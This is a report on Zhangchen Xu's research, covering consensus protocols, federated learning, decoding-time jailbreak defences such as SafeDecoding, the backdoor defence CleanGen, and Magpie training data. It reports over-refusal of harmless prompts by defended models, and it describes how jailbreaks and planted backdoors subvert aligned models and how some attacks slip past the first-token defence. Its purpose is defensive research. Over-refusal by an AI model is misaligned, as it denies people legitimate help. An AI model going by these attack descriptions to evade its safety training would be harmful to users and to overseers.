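# Zhangchen Xu: career and research on language-model safety and training data

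## Education, the Network Security Lab and the early work on federated learning

Zhangchen Xu (徐张晨) works on the safety and training data of large language models. He started out in distributed systems, the study of how computers work together when some of them fail or break the rules, and changed subject during a doctorate at the University of Washington in Seattle. According to a June 2026 copy of his home page, he was on leave from the doctorate and building a start-up.

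Most of his papers on language models are about either stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers by intervening while it writes, or finding cheap ways to produce training examples. He and his co-authors first had existing models write these examples, and later added automatic checks that the answers were right. Almost all of this work is joint, and the positions in it are those of all the authors.

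### Education and career

Xu received a joint bachelor's degree from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, and the University of Glasgow in 2022. Lei Zhang of Glasgow advised him, and he mainly studied distributed algorithms and blockchain systems, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. These details come from a January 2026 copy of his home page, where Xu also described himself as a fourth-year doctoral student in the University of Washington's Network Security Lab, under Radha Poovendran. He would therefore have started the doctorate in autumn 2022.

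Xu earned a master's degree along the way, with a thesis in electrical and computer engineering. *Magpie* (Xu, 2025) described a method for using existing chat models to generate training data. Poovendran chaired the thesis committee, and Payman Arabshahi was its other member.

By June 2026 Xu was on leave from the university. His GitHub profile that month still listed him as a PhD candidate in the lab, which is compatible with being on leave. In July, BakeLab, the research arm of the company Bake AI, listed him as a member. Neither copy of his home page mentions an internship, and the June copy gives no return date, so his status at the university after June is unknown.

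### Agreement among unreliable machines

The Glasgow work concerned distributed consensus, in which a group of computers, or nodes, agree on a value by exchanging messages even though some of them are faulty. A faulty node may crash, meaning that it stops permanently, or it may be Byzantine, meaning that it can do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different nodes to prevent agreement. A system of $N$ nodes can tolerate $t$ crashed nodes if $N > 2t$, but tolerating $t$ Byzantine nodes requires $N > 3t$ unless the nodes have extra tools such as digital signatures.

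The usual validity rule for consensus requires only that if all the honest nodes start with the same value, they end with it. When there are more than two options and the honest nodes differ, the group may settle on a value that only a faulty node proposed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*, set a stricter rule, that the result must be the option with the most honest votes. Their example has ten nodes, three of them Byzantine. The seven honest nodes vote 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so 0 should win. But if the three Byzantine nodes all vote for 1, an honest node counts five votes for 1 and three for 0, and cannot tell which votes to discard.

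Xu and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm can guarantee the right winner if the leading option is ahead of the runner-up by $t$ honest votes or fewer. They gave one protocol for elections with a wide enough margin and another for settings where a wrong answer is dangerous. The second protocol may fail to return a result, but any result it returns is the option with the most honest votes. Both protocols mainly assume a synchronous network, in which every message arrives within a known time.

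Xu also worked with the Glasgow group on coordinating moving cars, whose radio links are unreliable. In *Wireless Distributed Consensus in Vehicle to Vehicle Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) had nearby cars vote on a manoeuvre before carrying it out. They started from practical Byzantine fault tolerance, a standard protocol that works as long as fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty. Nodes in that protocol can abstain but cannot vote against a proposal, so a single car that sees an obstacle could lose to a majority that does not. Feng and colleagues added a veto round before the vote and a stage after it in which cars that know the outcome pass it on to cars that missed it, since a lane change is only safe if every car knows the outcome. In their simulations, the cars reached agreement despite poor reception and faulty sensors.

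Xu was already at Washington when both papers came out, and he continued this line of research alongside the work described below. *Distributed Consensus Network* (Li, Xu and colleagues, February 2025) breaks the best-known consensus protocols down into three patterns of communication (one node to many, many to one, many to many) and uses them to calculate how often a protocol fails when every link and every node has some chance of failing. The question matters because even small losses can slow a system. With one leader and six followers, two of which had crashed, losing just one message in twenty sharply increased the delay. Lei Zhang was again a co-author.

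### The lab, and learning from data that stays at home

The lab Xu joined belongs to the security side of electrical engineering. The University of Washington credits Poovendran as its founding director and lists his fields as wireless and sensor network security, privacy in public wireless networks, the security of computer-controlled physical systems, and adversarial modelling, which means working out formally what an attacker wants and can do. One of his projects, SOTERIA, includes a fault-tolerance scheme called BFT++, where BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance, a subject Xu had studied in Glasgow.

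Xu's first subject there was federated learning, a way for many participants to train one model together while each keeps its own data. Training goes in rounds. A server sends out the current model, a long list of numbers $w^t$. Each participant $i$ trains it a little on its private data $D_i$ and sends back only the change, $g_i^t$. The server then averages the changes, counting a participant with more data more heavily, and updates the model:

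$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \sum_i \frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\, g_i^t$$

Here $|D|$ is the total size of the data. The raw data never move, but a curious participant may still be able to work out from someone else's model what data it was trained on, and a dishonest one can submit a doctored model to spoil the result.

Defences against these two abuses conflict, because filtering out doctored models means inspecting each one, which compromises privacy. *Brave* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses both abuses in a version of federated learning with no central server. Each participant first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. The commitment hides the model's contents, and the participant cannot later substitute a different model without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. To compare their models, any two participants, $p$ and $q$, then add the same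 secret mask $v$ to their values, so that the others see $w_p + v$ and $w_q + v$ and can tell which is larger without learning either value.

After the values are sorted, everyone discards the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest at each position in the model, where $f$ is the greatest number of Byzantine participants the group is prepared to tolerate. The participants then average the remaining values, again without revealing anyone's numbers, and check the result against the seals. Xu and colleagues proved that this works for $N$ participants if $N > 3f + 2$, so a group needs at least six members to tolerate one Byzantine participant. All honest participants then hold the same model, and with a specified probability it is within a bounded distance of the model they would have reached if everyone had been honest. The method also relies on consensus, because the participants need a Byzantine-tolerant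 broadcast to be sure that everyone has seen the same seals.

Brave is proven to keep participants' values private, but participants do learn whose value is larger at each position, because the sorting depends on it. The team also tested Brave against three known attacks on MNIST and CIFAR10, two standard collections of small images, and got about the same accuracy as in training with no attacker. These tests are modest compared with what companies now train, though normal for research on federated learning.

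Another problem is how to divide credit among the participants. Some hold better data than others, and those with good data may want a reason to stay. If several banks train a model together and share the profit, they may want to divide the money according to how much each one's data helped. The server therefore needs a score for each participant, and researchers have proposed three kinds. The simplest relies on what participants report about their own data, which gives them a reason to lie. The second evaluates the models they send in, either by testing them on examples that the server holds or by measuring how close they come to the joint model. The third, drawn from game theory, estimates how much worse the joint model would be without a given participant. Since that can depend on the order in which participants joined, some methods use the Shapley value, an average over all possible orders,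 which is fairer but takes a lot of computation.

*ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference, showed that participants can manipulate such scores. The team tested five scoring methods with three models and three sets of images. Under all five methods, a dishonest participant with poor data could get itself rated as a valuable contributor. The joint model stayed accurate throughout, so a drop in quality would not reveal the cheating. The team also tried six countermeasures and found none adequate.

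The result holds only if the cheat knows which scoring method the server uses. Xu and colleagues consider this realistic because servers normally tell participants how the scoring works, for transparency. They do not assume that the cheat can see the scores. They use the banks as an illustration, but ran their experiments on image collections. How much money anyone could divert in a real consortium would depend on contracts and audits as well as on the scoring.

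Two of the six countermeasures extend older rules for filtering out bad models, and one of those rules, the trimmed mean, is central to Brave. Brave protects the joint model from sabotage, whereas the cheat in ACE wants an unearned share of the reward and has no wish to harm the model. A defence against sabotage therefore need not prevent this kind of cheating.

### The turn to language models

Xu's research shifted towards language models between November 2023 and February 2024. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was Xu's first joint paper on applications built on language models, and appeared in November, after the consensus papers and before Brave. Such an application, for example a search engine or a coding assistant, sits between the user and the model and rewrites the user's question before passing it on. The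 team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to examine what can go wrong in this arrangement, and named four properties that a safe application should have: integrity, source identification, attack detection and no loss of usefulness. Brave followed in January 2024. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a defence that changes how a chat model picks its words, followed in February.

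The rest of this report uses several terms from that field. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a procedure called decoding selects one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, among other methods, to turn a raw model into an aligned one, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to produce a response it was trained not to give.

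Both periods can be read as work on systems that receive input they cannot trust. In consensus and federated learning, a system has to work correctly even though it cannot vouch for the parties sending it messages. In the 2023 paper, messages pass in both directions through an application that may not be trustworthy, and a jailbreak is an input from someone with bad intentions. Xu does not draw this connection on his home page, where he lists distributed algorithms as something he worked on "during my undergrad & early PhD". The dates fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that a security lab turned to language models soon after ChatGPT made them important.

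His co-authors changed along with the subject. The table below shows how many of fifteen papers each person wrote with him. The fifteen are the ten with author lists in the January 2026 copy of the home page, plus Brave, the three consensus papers and the 2023 paper on applications.

| Co-author | Consensus (3 papers) | Federated learning (2) | Safety of language models (5) | Training data and methods (5) |
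|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei Zhang | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yuetai Li | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Radha Poovendran | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Fengqing Jiang | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Luyao Niu | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Jinyuan Jia | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bo Li | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bhaskar Ramasubramanian | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bill Yuchen Lin | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Jiang and Niu, both at Washington, are Xu's regular co-authors. Jiang shares lead authorship with Xu on several of the papers. Niu joined the lab as a postdoctoral researcher after completing a doctorate at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in 2022. Niu is now an assistant teaching professor in the same department and researches autonomous systems that stay trustworthy under attack. Yuetai Li is the only person in the table besides Xu who moved from Glasgow to Washington and into language-model research. Li was a student at Glasgow at the time of the voting paper, had moved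 to Washington by 2025, and shares first authorship with Xu on two papers about language models.

Most of the other co-authors worked with Xu on particular topics. Jia, of Pennsylvania State University, and Bo Li, who was at the University of Chicago when ACE appeared, are on papers about attacks and defences but none about training data. Ramasubramanian and Lin are only on papers about language models. Ramasubramanian also shares a provisional patent with Niu and Poovendran on protecting the privacy of training data. Lin was at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute outside the university, when SafeDecoding came out, and then co-authored three of the five papers on training data. Poovendran is the only person from the table on the other two, which introduced the datasets KodCode and Toucan.

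## Making a model safer while it generates text

Developers usually align a language model before release. Xu and his co-authors argued for doing some of the safety work later, during decoding. They observed that when a jailbreak succeeds, the most probable first word of the response is one like "Sure", but words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", still rank among the most likely next tokens. They took this as a sign of the model's "inherent awareness" of the attack, a strong term for a ranking of tokens, though their method needs only the ranking. A defence can therefore raise the probability of the refusal words without changing the deployed model.

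### How SafeDecoding works

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in August 2024, uses the original chat model and an "expert", a copy of that model with extra training in refusing harmful queries. For this training, the team collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud, weapons and animal abuse. (A 2025 poster by Xu and colleagues gives 32 queries in 16 categories.) The team put each query to the original model twice, used GPT-4 to discard any answer that did not clearly refuse, and fine-tuned the copy on the rest, at most 72 examples. This took less than a minute per model.

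The team fine-tuned on the model's own refusals because text from other sources can change which words a model is likely to start with. The two models would then share fewer likely tokens, and combining them might produce words that made no sense in context.

To choose a token, SafeDecoding takes the top $k$ tokens from each model's list and keeps the ones that are on both. It uses the smallest $k$ that leaves at least $c$ shared tokens, with $c = 5$ by default. The original model's list is there to keep answers varied and useful, and the expert's to keep them safe. Each shared token $x$ then gets a score,

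$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p(x)\bigr)$$

where $p(x)$ is its probability under the original model and $p_{\text{expert}}(x)$ its probability under the expert. The last step is to rescale the scores so that they add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0$ the scores are just the original model's probabilities, and with $\alpha = 1$ they are the expert's. Xu and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$, which goes well beyond the expert by tripling every difference between the two models.

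For example, suppose that under attack the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.20, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.35. The score for "Sure" is 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15, and for "Sorry" it is 0.20 + 3 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.65. If these are the only two tokens, rescaling gives probabilities of 0.19 and 0.81. "Sorry" is now much more likely, although both models rated "Sure" higher, because the extra training shifted probability toward "Sorry" and the formula amplifies that shift. On a harmless request, the two models should give mostly similar probabilities, so the formula changes little.

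With $\alpha = 3$, a token's score is negative whenever the expert gives it less than two-thirds of the probability that the original model gives it. If the expert had given "Sure" 0.35, the score would have been −0.15, which cannot be a probability. The SafeDecoding paper says only that the scores are normalised. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) mentions one method, the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. In the example above, softmax would give 0.38 and 0.62, a much weaker preference for "Sorry". The choice of method matters only if the program draws a token at random. Greedy decoding, the standard setting in the 2024 tests, always takes the token with the highest score, which is "Sorry" either way.

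SafeDecoding does this for only the first two tokens ($m = 2$), and the original model writes the rest of the response. Xu and colleagues reasoned that the opening words largely determine whether a model complies, and that steering every token would make the model slow and overcautious. In tests on the Vicuna model, higher values of $\alpha$, $m$ and $c$ reduced attack success up to a point, then made little difference. That point was the default value for $\alpha$ and $m$, and 7 for $c$, slightly above its default.

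### The 2024 results

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models, each with about seven billion parameters, against six jailbreak attacks. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the six attacks.

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 40–100% | 0–9% |
| Llama 2 | 0–32% | 0–4% |
| Guanaco | 59–100% | 2–18% |
| Falcon | 62–96% | 0–12% |
| Dolphin | 82–100% | 24–100% |

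The team also compared SafeDecoding with six other defences on Vicuna and Llama 2. On Vicuna, a filter for oddly worded prompts stopped one attack completely and had no effect on the other five. Against the DeepInception attack, none of the six defences brought the success rate below 88%, while SafeDecoding brought it to 0%.

Dolphin, an "uncensored" model, is the exception. It refused so rarely that the team had to instruct it to refuse before they could collect examples for the expert. The poor result fits the team's explanation that SafeDecoding can only amplify refusals the model was already likely to give.

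SafeDecoding appeared to affect ordinary users only slightly. On MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, scored from 1 to 10, Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07. Generating text took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. Replacing the original model with the expert would have been much worse. Vicuna's expert scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench because it tended to refuse harmless requests too, and one attack still succeeded against it 18% of the time, compared with 4% for SafeDecoding.

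The team's method of counting successful attacks favours this kind of defence. They treated an attack as a failure if the response contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". A response that apologizes and then does what the attacker wanted would count as safe, and SafeDecoding acts on those opening words. The team therefore also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each response from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The two measures agree on Vicuna, where average harm was between 1.08 and 1.44 across the six attacks. They sometimes disagree on Guanaco, where DeepInception had a success rate of 2% by the phrase count but an average harm score of 2.54.

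Xu and colleagues themselves reported that in 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then went along with the request. They called such cases rare, though that is about one in eight. They also expected attackers to look for ways around the defence, and proposed studying random choices of $\alpha$ and $m$ to make this harder.

### How the defence held up

Other researchers have confirmed the original results on the original models. In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested SafeDecoding on Vicuna against six attacks, four of them from the 2024 paper, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the responses were harmful. Attack success rates fell from 30–90% to 0–12%. Their figures also show that counting phrases can make a defence look worse than it is. For one attack, counting phrases gave a success rate of 40%, but GPT-4o-mini judged only 12% of the responses harmful.

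SafeDecoding's results are weaker on newer models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on two models in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. Compared with no defence, SafeDecoding raised the average share of attacks blocked from 31.0% to 32.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 19.3% on Mistral-7B. Against one attack, it lowered the share Qwen blocked from 93.8% to 67.5%. Zhao and colleagues were presenting a rival defence, and researchers have little reason to tune the methods they compare with their own.

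That concern applies less to Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed sixteen published defences without proposing their own. They ran nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 harmful requests for each. SafeDecoding cut the average attack success rate from 34.00% to 17.56%, but eleven of the other defences got it lower. Some of those did so by refusing nearly everything, which makes them useless in practice, but the method from Zhao and colleagues cut the rate to 5.11% while refusing no more harmless requests than SafeDecoding did. SafeDecoding had completely stopped the DeepInception attack on Vicuna, but on Llama the attack succeeded 44% of the time against SafeDecoding and 42% with no defence.

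SafeDecoding therefore still helps on some newer models, but the near-zero figures from 2024 apply only to models of that time. One possible reason is that the team explored the method's settings on Vicuna, and other models may need different ones. All of these tests used open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Refusing harmless requests

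Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. The 2024 SafeDecoding paper measured helpfulness mainly on ordinary requests, which rarely cause this problem. Later researchers tested SafeDecoding on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts written to look suspicious and 200 harmful ones, and their results vary widely.

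| Test | Model | How refusals were counted | No defence | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Language model as judge | 20.0% | 28.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Matching phrases | 26.8% | 65.6% |
| Mia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-mini as judge | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Mia and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | GPT-5-mini as judge | 2.4% | 15.6% |

Both teams used the same benchmark, so the differences must come mainly from the models and the judging. The two rows for Llama 2 show how much the judging matters. The counts differ by about 7 points with no defence and by 37 points with SafeDecoding. Many responses probably began with a stock refusal and then answered the question anyway. This would be the harmless counterpart of the 31 responses that refused and then complied, since in both cases the original model takes over after two tokens and may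 not continue the refusal.

Refusal rates also depend on the model. Without a defence, Llama 2 refused a fifth of the harmless prompts. The newer models refused far fewer, even though Mia and colleagues counted partial refusals too. The apparent improvement on Llama-3.1 is four prompts out of 250, too few to mean much. The increase in refusals on Qwen3.5 is more substantial, from 6 prompts to 39.

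SafeDecoding also shortened the working that Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, writes out before it answers. This fell from about 1,020 tokens per request with no defence to about 11. Responses took less than half as long, and the combined score for relevance, quality and helpfulness fell from 76% to 57%. This is probably because a reasoning model's first two tokens normally begin its working, so changing them can make it skip straight to an answer. SafeDecoding was designed for models that start answering at once.

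*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports similar variation among eleven defences other than SafeDecoding, with over-refusal depending on the combination of defence and model. Over-refusal was consistently worse on XSTest than on prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of everyday conversations, which suggests that a defence can seem harmless on ordinary requests and still cause over-refusal on borderline ones.

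Some newer decoding defences still make models refuse harmless requests. *SafeSpec* (2026) reports that SecDecoding had an over-refusal rate of 42% on XSTest, compared with 10% for SafeSpec. When SafeSpec's classifier flags possible harm, the method inserts a prompt to reflect instead of blocking the response, so the model can still answer if the flag was mistaken.

### Whether two tokens are enough

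Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, a weakness that researchers call shallow alignment. If a model gets past those tokens without refusing, it tends to continue with the harmful answer. SafeDecoding acts on the same few tokens, so it may have the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a class of attack that does not depend on the model choosing a bad opening, and SafeDecoding made practically no difference. On Vicuna, the attacks succeeded 65–69% of the time with SafeDecoding and 66–69% with no defence. On Llama 2 7B, they succeeded about a third of the time in both cases.

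Wang and colleagues' own method works throughout the response. A small expert model, trained to recover even after a bad start, proposes the next few tokens, and the program checks how often these agree with the combined choice of both models. Agreement is usually high for harmless requests. When it drops, the program stops requiring a token to be on both models' lists and accepts one from either, so a refusal remains available even if the large model ranks it low. This reduced the success rate of the same attacks on Vicuna to 10–15%. SafeDecoding did better against three more familiar attacks on Vicuna, which succeeded 0–4% of the time, compared with 8–18% under Wang and colleagues' method. They suggest that this was because their small expert's conversational style was too different from Vicuna's.

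The method from Zhao and colleagues also checks responses beyond their opening. At randomly chosen points, it gives a fine-tuned copy of the model the text so far, followed by the words "Note that this is". It measures how likely the copy is to continue with "illegal and unethical", and if the probability is high enough, it stops the response and returns a refusal. The user never sees the added words. The method blocked 95.1% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 98.2% on Mistral-7B. The check worked best right after harmful text appeared and was much less effective when run later.

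These results support Xu and his co-authors' original observation that a model under attack still carries some signal that a response is harmful, but they count against relying on the first two tokens alone to use that signal. The two-token limit was also meant to protect the quality of answers, but it does not always do so. When Wang and colleagues tested Vicuna on school mathematics problems, SafeDecoding reduced its score from 24.6% to 15.5%.

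### Planted backdoors and long reasoning

Xu also co-wrote papers, including ArtPrompt and ChatBug, that expose weaknesses in aligned models. Two other defence papers address problems SafeDecoding was not designed for.

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the EMNLP conference, describes a defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model through its training data. Developers who build on a public model often cannot inspect that data, so they cannot rule out a backdoor. A backdoored model gives unusually high probabilities to the words its attacker wants. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than a second, reference model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the reference model's choice.

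Like SafeDecoding, CleanGen compares two models, but it checks tokens throughout the response. Its second model has no special safety training and only needs to be free of the same backdoor, though a developer may find that hard to confirm. In the team's tests, CleanGen reduced the success of five backdoor attacks more than five other defences did.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning models, which may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Both the reasoning and the answer can contain harmful content. The team tested twelve such models and found that their safety did not match their reasoning ability. They then tried three changes to decoding, which made a model skip its reasoning, keep it short or extend it. All three could improve safety without training, but the first two restrict the reasoning that makes these models useful, and the third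 takes a lot of computing power. The team therefore also built a set of training examples with complete, safe reasoning. Two models fine-tuned on it became safer and kept their performance on six reasoning benchmarks.

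## Drawing training data from models that are already aligned

SafeDecoding's expert needed at most 72 training examples. Turning a raw model into a chat model takes far more instruction data, meaning pairs of a user request and a good response. Meta used more than 10 million examples to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It released the model for anyone to download but kept the examples private, as companies typically do. Xu and his co-authors argued that this secrecy holds back alignment research, and that outsiders can get good instruction data by having the released model write it. They presented their method, Magpie, at the ICLR conference in 2025, and it is also the subject of Xu's master's thesis.

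Earlier methods such as Self-Instruct also had models write the data, but unlike Magpie, they started from a small set of human-written "seed" questions and asked for more like them. The new questions tended to resemble the seeds, and variety fell as the dataset grew.

### How Magpie works

Chat software puts a user's message into a template before passing it to the model. One marker opens the user's turn, and others close it and open the assistant's. Alignment training uses conversations in this format, where a request follows the opening marker. When Magpie gives the model only that marker, the model therefore writes a request. In the thesis's example, it writes "What materials should I use to build a nest?" The program stops the model when it reaches the end of the user's turn.

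The program then puts this request into the full template and gives it back to the model, which answers as it would any user. The response about the nest begins "Building a nest! That's a wonderful project!" The request and response together make one training example. Repeating the first step gives different requests because the program picks each token partly at random. More randomness made the requests more varied and slightly harder, but lowered their quality. For the responses, the program always picked the most probable token.

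Xu lists eight measures for filtering the results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rates the quality and difficulty of each request. The program finds repeats by converting every request into a list of numbers and measuring the distance to its nearest neighbour. A reward model, trained to score responses roughly as people would, identifies poor ones such as refusals. The filters behind the two main datasets then kept the 300,000 examples with the longest responses.

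Three extensions use the same trick:

- For a longer conversation, the program adds another opening marker after the response, and the model writes a follow-up question.
- For preference data, the model answers one request five times and the reward model picks the best and worst answers. Developers can then train a model to favour the better one.
- For a particular subject or language, an instruction at the start describes the model as, for example, a mathematics assistant, and the requests it writes are then mostly about mathematics.

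The team made 3 million examples with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (Magpie-Air), which took 206 GPU hours, and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter model (Magpie-Pro), which took 614. At cloud prices, Magpie-Air cost about $360, or $0.12 per thousand examples, and Magpie-Pro cost about $1,100, or $1.10 per thousand.

### How the data compared with other datasets

To compare datasets, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of the same raw model, Llama-3-8B, on each one. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 requests, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult ones. In both benchmarks, a GPT model compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The AlpacaEval scores below include a correction for the judge's preference for long responses.

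| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (Llama 3) | 100,000 | 7.21% | 4.0% |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 8.29% | 3.6% |
| Evol Instruct | 143,000 | 8.52% | 5.1% |
| GenQA | 6.47 million | 9.05% | 3.0% |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.73% | 6.5% |
| Tulu V2 Mix | 326,000 | 9.91% | 5.4% |
| OpenHermes 1 | 243,000 | 9.94% | 4.4% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.89% | 8.2% |
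| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.62% | 8.7% |
| UltraChat, then UltraFeedback preferences | 272,000 | 18.36% | 14.8% |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | 22.66% | 14.9% |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.08% | 18.9% |
| Magpie-Air, then Magpie preferences | 400,000 | 45.48% | 35.9% |
| Magpie-Pro, then Magpie preferences | 400,000 | 50.10% | 35.7% |
| Meta's official Llama-3-8B-Instruct | over 10 million | 22.92% | 20.6% |

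Magpie-Pro also beat the other public datasets in every category of WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Several of the rival datasets contain responses from older models such as GPT-3.5, so their low scores may be due more to the responses than to the requests. The comparison with Self-Instruct avoids this problem because Xu ran both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 100,000 examples each, Magpie scored 20.17% on AlpacaEval 2 and Self-Instruct scored 7.21%.

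All three benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Magpie did less well on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. By the strict count, the model trained on filtered Magpie-Pro followed every instruction in 29.8% of prompts, tied with UltraChat for the lowest score, while OpenHermes 2.5 reached 38.1%. Unfiltered Magpie-Pro scored 33.8%, so filtering lowered the IFEval score even though it raised the AlpacaEval score.

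Reasoning was another weakness. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Magpie-Pro model scored 47.92%, compared with 71.72% for Meta's official model. Xu attributed the gap to the training data, in which more than half of the requests simply ask for information. Adding 150,000 Magpie examples in mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.08%.

Later researchers confirmed Magpie's lead over the older public datasets but not its lead over Meta's official model. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) repeated the AlpacaEval comparison. Magpie-Pro scored 24.06% and Meta's model 28.36% with GPT-4o as the judge, and 9.51% and 15.95% with GPT-5.

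Yin and colleagues attribute Magpie's limits to easy questions. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of Magpie-Pro's requests at 2.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.39 for their own dataset. Training on their dataset gave a score of 32.82% with only 30,000 examples. GPT-4o also wrote that dataset, so the two datasets differ in more than difficulty. But difficulty still mattered within their data, where 10,000 hard examples gave a score of 31.01% and 10,000 easy ones gave 21.86%.

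### Inherited faults, memorised text and licences

A model trained on another model's writing can learn that model's mistakes. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this as a reason to mix synthetic data with examples written by people. Magpie's filters offer limited protection because they rely on ratings from models and do not check whether an answer is correct.

Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, flagged only 0.87% of Magpie-Air and 0.65% of Magpie-Pro as harmful, mostly for financial, medical or legal advice. But in Xu's tests, a model trained on Magpie data refused 80% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 93% for Meta's official model. The official model's additional preference training may explain part of the gap.

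It is harder to say how much of the text is memorised. Developers often train a model to predict only the responses in their examples, which gives it no direct practice at writing requests. Xu and his co-authors found that Magpie works on such models anyway, and suggested that the models keep an "implicit memorization" of what requests look like. The team said they were not trying to extract private training data, but according to the thesis, they chose the most probable tokens for responses because those were more likely to come from the training data.

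Outsiders cannot measure how much Magpie's requests overlap with Meta's examples, because Meta has not published them. One sample request in the thesis is a version of the old riddle about light switches and bulbs, but the model could have learned it from anywhere on the web. Xu also checked whether Magpie's requests overlapped with the benchmarks, since overlap would have inflated the scores. He found none with Arena-Hard and close matches for at most 10 of the 805 AlpacaEval questions, typically common ones such as "What's the capital of Australia?"

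Whether a developer may use the data depends on which model generated it. Meta's original Llama 3 licence prohibits using the model's output to improve any large language model other than Llama 3 and its derivatives. Training the Llama 3 base model on Magpie data fits those terms, but training another company's model does not appear to. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped this ban, but it requires developers who distribute a model trained on the output to give it a name beginning with "Llama". Xu and his co-authors also released Magpie datasets generated by Llama 3.1, Qwen, Gemma and Phi models, which have their own licences.

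### Whether a stronger teacher writes better data

Magpie-Pro cost about nine times as much per example as Magpie-Air because its examples were generated by a larger model. Models trained on 300,000 unfiltered examples from either dataset had almost the same AlpacaEval score, 21.65% for Pro and 21.99% for Air.

For *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had twenty models from seven families write responses to the same requests. They trained five small base models, with between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on the responses and averaged their scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In one test, on a 4-billion-parameter Llama model, the teachers ranked as follows.

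| Model that wrote the responses | Average score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.90% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 13.17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.05% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.91% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.62% |
| GPT-4 | 5.72% |

Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 came last because it wrote shorter responses, which the judges score lower. If so, its result reflects the judges' preference for longer responses as well as how useful its responses are for training.

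They found that a bigger model in the same family can be a worse teacher, and called this the "Larger Models' Paradox". The effect is often small. With Magpie requests, Llama-3.1-70B was a better teacher than the 405-billion-parameter version for four of the five base models, but by less than one point each time. In another test, the average score ranged from 12.5% to 13.4% depending only on which sample of the training data was drawn. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a larger teacher may not help than that it does harm. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two best teachers overall, was the largest in its family. Xu's home page gives the paper's title as "Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

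The team's explanation is compatibility. They compared a strong teacher's responses to a college textbook given to a primary school pupil. To predict which teacher will work best without training a model on each one's data, they proposed a compatibility-adjusted reward:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

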